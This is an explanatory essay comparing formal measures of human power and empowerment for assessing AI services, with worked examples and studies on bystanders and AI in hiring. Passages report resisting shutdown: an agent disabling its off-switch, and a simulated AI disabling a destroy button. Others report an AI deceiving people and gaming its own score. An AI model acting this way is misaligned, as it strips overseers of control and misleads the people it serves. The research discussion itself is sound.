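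An assessor could instead calculate the score from what a person believes her actions will do. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its own estimate, which depends on how well it understands the world. If the owner of the remote doesn't know which button does what, every button seems to her to offer the same mix of possible results, so her estimate is zero. But a resident who wrongly trusted the scrambled menu would estimate 3 bits and get nothing she asked for, so the assessor would also need to check that people's expectations were accurate.

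Another reply is that people can learn what each option does. A resident who knew the eight possible results could work out the scrambled menu after seven requests, and would then have all the control that the score implies. Learning by trial and error is less practical with a remote control for the universe, because one wrong button might be fatal.

### Control over details that nobody cares about

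Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also describe a robot that can either let a person operate seven switches that have no bearing on any of her four possible goals, or help her reach whichever goal she has. She has three turns. With the switches, she can flip one or do nothing each turn, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 possible sequences, or 9 bits. With the robot's help, she can reach one of four goals on one of three turns, or reach none, which gives 13 possibilities, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches.

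This is the same weakness that affects counting options. An app with 50 colour schemes offers 5.6 bits of control over its appearance, more than version B's 3 bits of control over housing, schooling and the rest.

The usual remedy is to decide in advance which parts of the world count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a mathematical "sensor" that picks out the features an agent seeks to control. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle is. However, someone with poor eyesight might object to a measure that leaves out how an app looks.

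A low empowerment score is more informative than a high one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that someone who can reliably attain any of N separate goals must have at least log<sub>2</sub> N bits of empowerment, which is 3 bits for eight goals. If a resident's score fell from 3 bits to 2, she could no longer be sure of getting each of the eight kinds of help, whatever else she had gained. But a rise from 2 bits to 3 would not prove that she could get anything she wanted.

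### How far ahead, and in how much detail

The score also depends on how far ahead the assessor looks. As Klyubin and colleagues explain, the measure detects only what a person's actions can affect within the chosen period.

Suppose a resident in version A has one problem to solve and each request takes a week. The service scores 1.5 bits after one week. If she can repeat a failed request, she has a 75% chance of success within two weeks and the score is 2.25 bits, above the old office's 2. Only the one-week score is relevant for someone who faces eviction in ten days.

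In version B, the score is 3 bits for any period that ends before the operator withdraws the service. For requests made afterwards, the score is zero if residents have forgotten how to manage without the service. A very long period can also hide a loss. If people who lose their savings can rebuild them in twenty years, a measure based only on where they could be after thirty years might show no change. Assessors should therefore report the score for several periods, including one that extends past any likely withdrawal.

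The score also depends on how detailed the description of outcomes is. A thermostat with eight settings one degree apart offers 3 bits. With settings every half degree, it offers 4 bits, although few people would notice the difference. Counting "nothing happens" as an outcome can also change the score. If residents can choose to make no request, the old office has five possible results and scores 2.3 bits instead of 2, while version A still scores 1.5 because its failures look the same as making no request. Assessors can limit this problem by fixing the description before they compare two services, but a different description could still change which one scores higher.

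### The artist who can only choose

The forum post on disempowerment contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with one who prompts an AI system and picks from what it produces. Suppose an image generator offers four pictures, the artist picks one, and the generator offers four variations on it. Each choice gives her 2 bits of control. Ten rounds give her 20 bits, enough to select one picture from about a million, but none of those pictures might resemble the one she had in mind.

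One reader of the post compared a piano with a programming language for sound. The language can produce any sound the piano can, and many more, but most people could make the music they want more easily on the piano. Information-theoretic empowerment would be higher for the language if it were calculated over everything a user could type.

Choosing among finished pictures may still be a gain for someone who can't draw. Photographers and film editors also do much of their work by selection. The loss of control is clearest for an artist who could once make what she imagined and now has to accept the nearest available picture.

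The post suggests checking how well people can predict what a system will do. An assessor could ask the artist to describe a picture before she starts, then compare how close she gets with the generator and with her old tools. Heitzig and Potham's measure addresses a similar question by scoring people's chances of reaching particular goals.

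## Power as the chance of attaining many possible goals

If a menu is scrambled so that every request brings the wrong kind of help, a resident has 3 bits of information-theoretic empowerment but no chance of getting what she asks for. Goal-attainment measures avoid this result because they measure her chances of getting what she might want. An assessor doesn't need to know which goal she has, but must decide which goals are possible and predict how she would pursue them.

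### Average success across possible goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a measure, POWER, to study why AI agents with very different objectives might all try to gain control over their surroundings. An assessor can apply the same definition to a person.

A goal here is a reward function, R, which gives every state of the world a score. Let V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) be the highest total score that someone could collect from state s onwards. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. POWER averages over possible goals:

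POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) ÷ γ] × average over R of [V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the score for where she already is, which she can't change. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

For example, suppose people's goals concern which town they live in, and each town's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who can never leave her town has a POWER of 1/2, the average score. Someone who can settle in either of two towns has 2/3, the average of the higher of two random scores. Someone who can settle in one town and visit another, but has to come straight back after each visit, can spend at most half her time in the second town. If γ is close to 1, her POWER is about 7/12, between the other two.

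This ranking depends on which goals are possible. If everyone wanted to live in the first person's town, she would have the highest possible POWER despite having no choice. Turner and colleagues respond by considering every way to rearrange the towns' scores. For each arrangement that favours the first person, swapping two scores produces an arrangement that favours the person with a choice, so having more options helps at least as often as it hurts. But this comparison gives every arrangement equal weight, and they acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice.

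POWER also assumes that people always act in the best possible way. Every lottery has a winning ticket, so a person who always chose perfectly would buy it, but nobody would say she has the power to win the lottery. Similarly, a remote control for the universe would give its owner enormous POWER even if she didn't know what any button did.

Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version that uses the best plan a person knows about. In their example, a person could end up in any of five final states, but reaching two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. If scores are again random between 0 and 1, her POWER is 1/2 while she acts at random. It rises to 3/4 once she learns how to reach the other three states, even though nothing else in the world has changed. It would be 5/6 if she could reach all five.

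### A penalty for changing what an agent can attain

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used a similar idea to discourage AI agents from doing damage. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives an agent its main task and a set of n auxiliary goals. Let Q<sub>i</sub>(a) be how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and Q<sub>i</sub>(∅) how well it could do so after doing nothing. The penalty for the action is:

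Penalty(a) = |Q<sub>1</sub>(a) − Q<sub>1</sub>(∅)| + … + |Q<sub>n</sub>(a) − Q<sub>n</sub>(∅)|

Designers divide this by a scaling factor, multiply it by a weight, λ, and subtract the result from the agent's ordinary reward. For example, pushing a crate into a corner where the agent can't retrieve it affects many goals, so it carries a large penalty. In experiments on small grids, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals prevented this kind of damage.

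The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. Otherwise, an agent that expected its operators to switch it off could stop them without penalty, because staying on would only improve that ability. In one test, an agent that learnt by trial and error still disabled its off-switch, because the penalty compared only the next step and missed most of the delayed effect. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting λ while the agent runs, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur.

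Heitzig and Potham point out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's ability to attain goals rather than people's. An assessor could still borrow its method of comparing an action with doing nothing, but would need to record gains and losses separately, because the penalty alone would treat a resident who gained a service and one who lost a service as equally affected.

### The chance of attaining one goal

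Heitzig and Potham designed their own measure for people. They define a goal as a set of states in which something the person wants is true, such as all the states in which her landlord has returned her deposit. Her attainment probability for goal g in state s, C<sub>g</sub>(s), follows three rules:

- If g is already true, C<sub>g</sub>(s) = 1.
- If g is not true and nothing more can happen, C<sub>g</sub>(s) = 0.
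- Otherwise, C<sub>g</sub>(s) = γ × the average of C<sub>g</sub>(s′) over the possible next states, s′.

The average weights each next state by its probability if she acts as someone with that goal would. The discount γ is again between 0 and 1.

An assessor can calculate this by working backwards. Suppose a resident uses version A of the AI service, in which half of all requests fail. She can make two attempts that take a week each, and γ is 0.9 per week. If the first attempt fails, her score before the second is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Her score before the first is therefore 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45), or about 0.65. Without the discount it would be 0.75, her chance of succeeding within two weeks. Guaranteed help at the old office would score 0.9 if it also took a week.

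Heitzig and Potham start from general requirements. For example, the score must be zero only when the person cannot reach the goal, and it must rise when her later chances improve. They chose the discounted probability because it is the simplest of the formulas that meet these requirements.

### Combining the chances into one score

A person's individual power, I, combines her attainment probabilities for all the goals on the list:

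I(s) = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> C<sub>g</sub>(s)<sup>ζ</sup>

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and determines how much reliability matters. If a person can choose among k goals and is certain to attain whichever one she chooses, her score is log<sub>2</sub> k bits.

Heitzig and Potham prove that this is the only formula that meets seven requirements, apart from the value of ζ and the choice of bits as the unit. Four of the requirements together lead to a sum in which each goal contributes an amount that depends only on its own attainment probability. Renaming the goals or adding one that she has no chance of attaining must not change the score. The score must rise smoothly whenever any goal becomes easier to attain. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which of them scores higher.

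The fifth requirement, a preference for reliability, is that moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power. If two goals each have a 50% chance, changing their chances to 60% and 40% must raise the score. A goal's contribution must therefore grow faster than its probability. With ζ = 2, for instance, the sum rises from 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

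The sixth requirement is that delaying every goal in two situations equally must not change which situation scores higher. Multiplying all the probabilities by the same number therefore can't change the order, which leads to adding up powers of the probabilities, C<sup>ζ</sup>. Adding up their logarithms would also preserve the order, but a single unattainable goal would then make the score minus infinity.

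Finally, the measure needs a logarithm so that the bits from unrelated choices add together, as they did for the traveller choosing a town and a day.

The proof shows which requirements someone must accept to use the formula, but not that those requirements are right. Like the axioms that lead to counting options, these requirements give no extra weight to variety.

### Scoring the advice office

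The table below ignores delay and leaves "nothing gets done" off the list of goals.

| Service | Chance of attaining each goal | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 | Information-theoretic empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old office | 4 goals at 100% | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Version A, one attempt | 8 goals at 50% | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
| Version A, two attempts | 8 goals at 75% | 2.6 bits | 2.2 bits | 2.25 bits |
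| Version B | 8 goals at 100% | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Version B with a scrambled menu | 8 goals at 0% | No power | No power | 3 bits |

With ζ = 2, each of version A's eight goals contributes 0.5² = 0.25. The sum is 2, which gives 1 bit, so a resident loses 1 bit when version A replaces the old office. With ζ = 1, the sum is 4 and the two services score the same. In general, version A scores 3 − ζ bits, so any preference for reliability (ζ > 1) makes it worse than the old office. To match the old office with ζ = 2, version A's requests would have to succeed about 71% of the time.

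Heitzig and Potham also require every state to belong to at least one goal, which prevents negative scores. "Nothing gets done" would then count as a goal that a resident can attain by staying at home. This would add 1 to each sum, giving the old office 2.3 bits and version A 1.6 bits with ζ = 2. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement, so a person who can't attain any goal on the list scores minus infinity, which the table shows as "No power".

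The remote control for the universe also gets a more sensible score. Its 1,000 buttons are unlabelled, so its owner has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting any particular result, and her individual power with ζ = 2 is about −10 bits.

The two measures also give different results in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 simple environments, each with 50 possible situations, and compared how different measures ranked the situations. The average rank correlation between information-theoretic empowerment and individual power was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These environments made a high correlation more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal and none of the menus was scrambled.

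### How much should reliability count?

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of their work, illustrates the preference for reliability with coins. One person chooses between two certain outcomes, and another chooses between two coin tosses that together have four possible outcomes. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2, the first still has 1 bit, but the second has none, because log<sub>2</sub>(4 × 0.5²) = 0. The first person plausibly has more power, since she can plan around what she chooses.

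But the same exponent can rank having no choice above having a better chance of success. With ζ = 2, one certain goal scores slightly higher than three goals at 50% each. If a person were equally likely to want any of those three goals, she would get what she wants a third of the time with the certain goal and half the time with the uncertain ones. Only ζ = 1 always matches her average chance of getting what she wants. A possible defence of ζ = 2 is that squaring a probability gives the chance of succeeding twice in a row, and many plans need more than one thing to go right.

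Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. If there are four possible outcomes, a person who can choose among them has 2 bits of power. If her actions make no difference, she has 0 bits when the outcome is always the same and −2 bits when it is random. A prisoner who gets the same meal every day therefore has more power than one who gets one of four meals at random, though neither can choose. Symmetry makes the scale tidy but isn't evidence of how much reliability people need, so an assessor should report results for several values of ζ.

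### Why a longer menu can reduce power

The standard form of POWER never falls when someone gains an option, because it assumes they choose perfectly and can ignore any option that doesn't help them. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power allows for mistakes, so an extra option can lower it.

In a standard model of fallible choice, a person picks the option that meets her goal with a probability proportional to e<sup>β</sup>, and each of the other options with a probability proportional to 1. The number β measures how consistently she chooses well. If β is 0 she picks at random, and if β is 2 she is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. With k options, her chance of choosing correctly is:

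e<sup>β</sup> ÷ (e<sup>β</sup> + k − 1)

If each option meets a different goal, her individual power is log(k × p<sup>ζ</sup>), where p is this chance. Her power is highest when k is about (e<sup>β</sup> − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1). For β = 2 and ζ = 2, the formula gives 6.4, so the best menu has six options.

| Number of options | Chance of choosing correctly | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
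| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 4 | 71% | 1.02 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 8 | 51% | 1.08 bits |
| 16 | 33% | 0.80 bits |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 bits |

Each new option lets a resident attain one more goal, but it also adds a mistake she can make when pursuing any of the others. The extra goal matters more when she has few options, but the added mistakes matter more when she has many. For a resident with β = 2, version B's advantage over the old office shrinks from 1 bit to 0.06 bits.

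The ideal number of options depends heavily on the values chosen for human error (β) and the preference for reliability (ζ). It is about two if β is 1 and about nineteen if β is 3. If ζ is 1, there is no limit, because each further option raises the score slightly.

It also assumes that people see all the options at once. If version B led to the same eight services through three questions with two answers each, a resident with β = 2 would get each question right 88% of the time and all three right 68% of the time. Ignoring the extra time, her power would be 1.9 bits instead of 1.08. This fits the experiments on choice overload, where the effect of extra options depended on how hard the decision was. A town that found its menu too long could try reorganising it before removing any services.

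### Which goals count

As with the forty kinds of tax form, the score depends on how the assessor divides up the goals. The cut-down service introduced earlier offers seven kinds of help but none with housing disputes, so it scores 2.8 bits against the old office's 2. If the assessor instead divides housing disputes into eight goals, such as stopping an eviction, recovering a deposit and getting damp repaired, the old office can help with all eight as well as the three other goals it already served. Its score rises to log<sub>2</sub> 11, or 3.5 bits, which puts it ahead of the cut-down service even though neither service has changed.

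Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list of goals may divide some goals into many more variations than others, and that some goals are much broader than others. They suggest dropping the list and treating every possible state of the world as a goal. An assessor then cannot choose a convenient list, but the result depends on how finely the model describes the world, as it does with information-theoretic empowerment.

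Weighting goals by how likely people are to have them reduces this problem, because splitting a goal also splits its weight. Using the probabilities from the Arrow's formula example, the weighted sum with ζ = 1 ranks the services as that formula did, and version A and the cut-down service tie at 0.5. With ζ = 2, version A falls to 0.25. The cut-down service stays at 0.5 because it is reliable whenever it can help.

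However, weights reduce the influence of unusual goals. If a town kept updating the weights, it would record a smaller loss from closing a service if people had already given up on that service.

An assessor should therefore check whether reasonable changes to the list or the weights reverse the ranking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system trained to maximise individual power could influence the choice of goals to improve its own score.

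### Goals about how something happens

A resident may want to win her appeal without letting anyone see her medical records, or may want to write the appeal herself. A measure based only on whether she wins will miss these goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give two other examples of goals that depend on more than the final outcome: eating an apple after finishing a coffee, and never entering a particular room.

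They solve this by including the history of events in each state, so that "won the appeal with her records kept private" and "won the appeal after sharing her records" become different states, and the same formulas then apply. Version B might no longer offer everything the old office did, since residents could previously get help from a person and now can't.

This makes the measure better reflect what people want, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly, so the assessor again has to decide which differences matter. Someone with a medical appeal may care a great deal whether a person or a machine helped them, while someone renewing a parking permit may not care at all.

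Discounting also creates a problem for goals that involve avoiding something. A resident attains the goal of winning an appeal on the day she wins, but she attains the goal of keeping her records private for ten years only when the ten years are over. If γ is 0.9 per year, her score for the privacy goal is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, even if her records are certain to stay private. An assessor can avoid this by setting γ to 1 over a fixed period, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do in their examples.

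### Predicting what people would do

Every attainment probability depends on predicting how someone would act if she had a particular goal. Most people have only a few of the goals on the list, so an assessor can't watch them pursue the rest. Records of people who had those goals can help, but someone who has filed three medical appeals may be much better at filing them than a first-time applicant.

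Errors in these predictions directly affect the score. A model in which all residents read well and have phones would give the resident who reads poorly and has no phone 3 bits under version B, although her real chance of getting anything done is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that their guarantees apply to the modelled person, and to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

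Heitzig and Potham suggest a model that mixes habit with fallible deliberation. It can also include a person's expectations about what others will do, which often come from social norms. Because the model includes mistakes, safeguards against them can raise a person's score, whereas they don't count in information-theoretic empowerment. In one example, a person gives an AI system one of two commands, with a 10% chance of error each time she responds, and γ is 0.99 per step. If the system obeys at once, her score for each goal is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, the score rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers the score slightly, because it adds delay and she may reject a correct command by mistake.

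A model that is useful for training an AI system may be less suitable for measuring people's power. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version assumes that people expect the AI to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They chose this assumption to encourage the AI to make clear commitments, not because they thought it was realistic. A measure based on it could underestimate how much people can do when they trust a system and have good reason to.

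### False beliefs and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI system designed to increase their measure of human power might deceive people about one another. Suppose two neighbours would each help pay for a shared repair only if they believed the other had already agreed. The AI could falsely tell each that the other had agreed, and both would get the repair. Their attainment probabilities would rise, and the formula would not account for the lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty when people's beliefs about others differ from the AI's predictions.

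They also expect such a system to resist destruction in many circumstances. In their model, a working pause or destroy button gives a person one extra bit of power, because she can decide whether to press it. The pause button removes the AI's help temporarily and the destroy button removes it permanently. In one simulation, the AI's help raised the person's power from 90 to 100 bits. The AI kept the pause button working if it put the chance of her pressing it at each step below about one in eleven, but it disabled the destroy button unless she was very unlikely to use it.

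Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power, a score that gives more weight to those with the least. That defence depends on the score being right. An AI that overestimated how much it helped people would have more reason to disable the button just when someone might need to press it.

The evidence so far is almost entirely theoretical. The 2026 paper consists of proofs and simplified examples. The 2025 version also includes an experiment in which a robot and one simulated person moved around a small grid. The person was behind a locked door, and the robot didn't know which square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learnt to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in larger, more realistic settings.

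## Other people: when helping one person weakens another

The robot that learnt to fetch a key and unlock a door had only one person to help, but most AI systems work among many people. Scoring each person separately and adding up the results can give the wrong answer, because people share some means and compete for others, and some means are power over other people.

A plain-language guide to tenants' rights is a shared means. One resident can use it without leaving less for her neighbours, so it makes sense to count the gain once for each person who can read it.

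An appointment with the town's only housing officer is rivalrous. Suppose one is left this week and any of ten residents could book it. Each can choose whether to take it, so each scores 1 bit and their scores add up to 10 bits. But only eleven outcomes are possible, because either one of the ten gets the appointment or nobody does, and log<sub>2</sub> 11 is about 3.5 bits. If one resident has an AI assistant that books appointments the moment they appear, her chance of getting one rises to nearly 100% and everyone else's falls to nearly zero.

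When one person gains power over others, the total control across all of them may not change. Suppose three shop workers each choose one of four shifts. Each has 2 bits of control over her working hours, which makes 6 bits in total, and their manager has none. The manager then buys scheduling software and sets the shifts himself. He can choose among 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rotas, so the total is still 6 bits, but the workers no longer have any control over their hours.

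### Power to and power over

Philosophers call the ability to bring something about "power to", and the ability to affect what other people do or can do "power over". In 1651, Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the means "to obtain some future apparent Good". More recently, Peter Morriss defined it as a capacity to bring about outcomes. *The Grammar of Social Power* places both definitions in a tradition that treats power as a relation between a person and an outcome. Information-theoretic empowerment and the goal-attainment measures also fit this tradition.

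A rival tradition treats power as a relation between people. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), held that one person exercises power over another by affecting her in a way that goes against her interests. An assessor applying this definition must decide what her interests are, a judgment that a goal-independent measure is supposed to avoid.

Keith Dowding's version is easier to use. He distinguishes outcome power, the ability to bring about outcomes, from social power, the ability to do so by deliberately changing other people's incentives. An assessor can check whether a manager can change a worker's options and the drawbacks of each, even if the assessor doesn't know which shift the worker would like.

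*The Grammar of Social Power* argues that the power people have by acting together can be a basis for power over others, and vice versa. For example, the three shop workers might regain some control by agreeing that none of them will work nights unless the manager consults them, which would give them joint power over him. An assessor should therefore record control over other people separately from control over things, and note who holds it, before deciding whether it is a gain or a loss.

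### Bystanders on a grid

People can also lose control when nobody is trying to gain power over them. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a bystander, someone affected by an AI system that is serving another person. They measured her effective empowerment, the information that her actions carry about what happens next, and compared two assistants in the same surroundings:

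D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over time, with later moments counting for less. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander relative to the reference. In the experiments, the reference was an assistant that acted at random. A random assistant may block or free people by accident, so it is not quite the same as having no assistant.

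Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when bystanders lose control. Call an assistant's action a trade-off if it increases the user's control and costs the bystander at least δ bits, counting later effects. Let η be the number of extra trade-offs that the trained assistant makes compared with the reference. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else that the trained assistant does differently. She loses control overall if:

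η × δ > ε

For example, ten extra trade-offs that each take at least 0.2 bits from her add up to a loss of at least 2 bits, which gains of up to 1.5 bits elsewhere can't offset. This is close to simple arithmetic, and it doesn't predict how often assistants make such trade-offs. But the theorem holds even if the assistant doesn't intend harm.

To see how often bystanders lost control, the researchers generated 400 layouts of a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked to a target square, and whenever one of them reached a target, a new one appeared elsewhere. The assistant could move boxes out of the user's way. The researchers trained one version to increase the user's control over where she would be three steps later, and another to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. Neither version had any incentive to protect the bystander's control.

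| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost control: assistant increases the user's control | Bystander lost control: assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% of layouts | 49% of layouts |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

A more able assistant sometimes did less harm. Among assistants trained to increase the user's control, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box instead of only those beside them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the more able assistants had more ways to help the user and so were less likely to get in the bystander's way.

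The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects on the two versions. The goal-inferring assistant may have treated her movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to work out, and freezing her removed that noise. The other version already assumed she would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze her.

Some of the harm came from obstruction. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stayed on the bystander's target. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it because freeing her did nothing for the user.

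The percentages don't estimate how often real assistants harm bystanders. Every layout started with boxes placed around the user, on a grid of only 25 squares. The software estimated control by assuming that everyone, including the assistant, would move at random for the next three steps. Its estimates therefore reflected where the assistant had left the boxes better than what the assistant was likely to do next.

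The simulated people planned routes to their targets and never adapted to the assistant. A real colleague could complain, book rooms earlier, get an assistant of her own or give up. Some of these responses would reduce her loss and others would make it worse. Agents with fixed behaviour can't show which is more common, or whether people would care about the kind of control they had lost.

### Why reachability can miss the loss

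AI researchers already had ways to penalise harmful side effects, such as measuring reachability, meaning which states of the world can still come about. Yang and colleagues point out that a state can remain reachable even when a person's own actions no longer help bring it about.

One of their examples is a manager's AI assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and popular times, making it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate their work. Suppose a team member used to choose freely among four weekly slots, and the assistant now gives her one at random. She could still end up in any of the four, so a reachability measure would show no change, even though her control has fallen from 2 bits to zero. A goal-attainment measure would also show the loss, because her chance of getting the slot she wants has fallen from 100% to 25%.

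### One score for many people

An assessor who has measured everyone's power still needs a way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Heitzig and Potham combine people's individual power, I, into a single total, P:

P = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ 2<sup>−ξI</sup>

The sum covers everyone affected, and a smaller sum gives a higher P. The number ξ (xi) is greater than zero and determines how strongly the total favours people with little power. If ξ is 1, someone who can choose among k sure outcomes adds 1/k to the sum, so going from one option to two reduces the sum by 1/2, while going from 16 to 32 reduces it by only 1/32.

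Suppose two people have 2 bits each. The sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so P is 1. An AI system then raises one of them to 4 bits and lowers the other to 1 bit. The sum becomes 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16, and P falls to about 0.83, although the two people now have 5 bits between them instead of 4.

The next table compares P with a plain sum and with a rule that judges each situation by its worst-off person.

| Power of the two people | Plain sum | P, with ξ = 1 | Worst-off person |
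|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 bits and 1 bit | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 4 bits and 2 bits | 6 | 1.68 | 2 |
| 4 bits and 1.9 bits | 5.9 | 1.60 | 1.9 |

The plain sum ranks the second situation above the first, even though one person has lost half her power. The worst-off rule ranks the third the same as the first, although one person gains and nobody loses. It ranks the fourth below the first, although one person loses only a tenth of a bit and the other gains two. P ranks both the third and the fourth above the first. Raising ξ brings P's rankings closer to those of the worst-off rule, and lowering it towards zero brings them closer to those of the plain sum.

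To reduce the harm to bystanders, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the plain sum of the user's and the bystander's control, and compared it with one that served only the user. The user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 layouts. The new one increased the bystander's control in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did worse at reaching her own goals. The researchers leave open how much each person should count, which is hard to settle when one of them has paid for the assistant.

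Heitzig and Potham derive their total from a list of requirements, as they did with individual power. Everyone must count equally, any individual gain must raise the total, and so must moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, provided the weaker one doesn't overtake the other. Less obviously, adding an all-powerful person must leave the total unchanged, so adding anyone else lowers it. One person with 2 bits of power has a P of 2, but two such people have a P of 1. An assessor can use the formula to compare two services for the same residents, but a town's score would fall if its population grew while everyone's power stayed the same.

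The formula also does not fully account for power over people. With the control scores from the shop example and ξ = 1, P falls from about −0.8 to −1.6 when the manager takes over the rota, so it reflects the change that the plain sum missed. But the control he has taken from his staff still counts as a gain for him. Heitzig and Potham say they have not studied people's ability to influence one another's power.

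### Protecting a person's last choice

With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one of them loses hers, no gain for the other can make up for it. More generally, the loss outweighs any gains to up to 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1 other people who also started with 1 bit, which is three people if ξ is 2 and seven if it is 3.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this aversion to inequality may seem extreme. If each of two people could choose only between tea and coffee, the formula would rule out taking that choice from one of them, even if doing so gave the other every opportunity in the world. They defend this aversion by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that each person is entitled to a small area of choice no matter what others might gain by removing it.

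That defence is less convincing for a whole town. Suppose 10,000 residents have 1 bit each, ξ is 1, and one resident loses her only choice. The total still rises if everyone else gains 0.00015 bits, far too little for anyone to notice, so the formula gives her little protection. ξ would have to be at least 13.3 to rule out the trade however much the others gained, and the formula would then behave almost like the worst-off rule. A separate minimum for each person, like the one London and Heidari propose for capabilities, would protect her more directly.

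The choice of ξ also decides the result for the advice office. In this example there are ten residents, one of whom reads poorly and has no phone, and "nothing gets done" counts as a goal that everyone can attain. With the old office, each resident has five sure goals, so with ξ = 1 the sum is 10 × 1/5 = 2. With version B of the AI service, in which every request succeeds, nine residents have nine sure goals and the tenth has only one. The sum is 9 × 1/9 + 1 = 2, so the services tie. The old office does better if ξ is above 1, and version B does better if it is below 1. Version B would be chosen under the plain sum, and the old office under the worst-off rule.

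### When both sides use AI

Job applications are a real case of rivalry in which both sides now use AI. Recruiters handle about 291 applications for each hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby cited in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026). The average application is therefore about a third as likely to succeed. An applicant who uses AI to send three times as many applications has roughly the same chance of being hired as before, while one who sends the same number has a lower chance. AI is probably not the only cause, since the 2021 figure predates ChatGPT and hiring has slowed since the post-pandemic boom.

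Better evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term work. In April 2023, it gave workers on some of its paid plans a button that wrote cover letters for them. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed 5.8 million applications from before and after the launch. Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of hearing from an employer by about 5%, though the estimate is not robust.

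Tailoring a letter to the job also became less useful to applicants. The link between tailoring and hearing from an employer weakened by 52% overall, and by 36% for letters written without the tool. Workers who wrote their own letters therefore got less from their effort, because employers could no longer distinguish it from the tool's output. Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of interviews or hires, so any advantage for the tool's users probably meant fewer interviews or hires for other applicants. Employers relied more on workers' past reviews when choosing whom to contact, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the website launched its tool, so the tool may not explain the whole change.

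Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same website to simulate a market in which letters reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, workers as a group lost 4% of their net benefit from the market, and employers gained less than 1%. If the least able workers had fewer opportunities to begin with, a total like P could improve even though workers as a whole were worse off. The real market changed less, at least at first. Cui and colleagues found no fall in wages, but workers had used the new tool for only about 17% of letters.

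When employers use AI to screen applications, the applicant's choice of AI model can matter too. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) started from 2,245 résumés written by people and found that AI screeners favoured versions they had written. As a result, applicants who happened to use the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, according to *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026).

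Pagan and colleagues had eleven models write letters for 500 candidates and nine models score them. In the worst pairing, about 8% of well-matched candidates lost out to weaker ones purely because a less favoured model had written their letters, even though the screener could also see their CVs. Two small models that applicants can run free on a laptop consistently ranked near the bottom with the screeners. No provider can withdraw such models, but that security is less useful to someone whose applications keep failing. The study used no human recruiters, and many employers may not let software decide alone.

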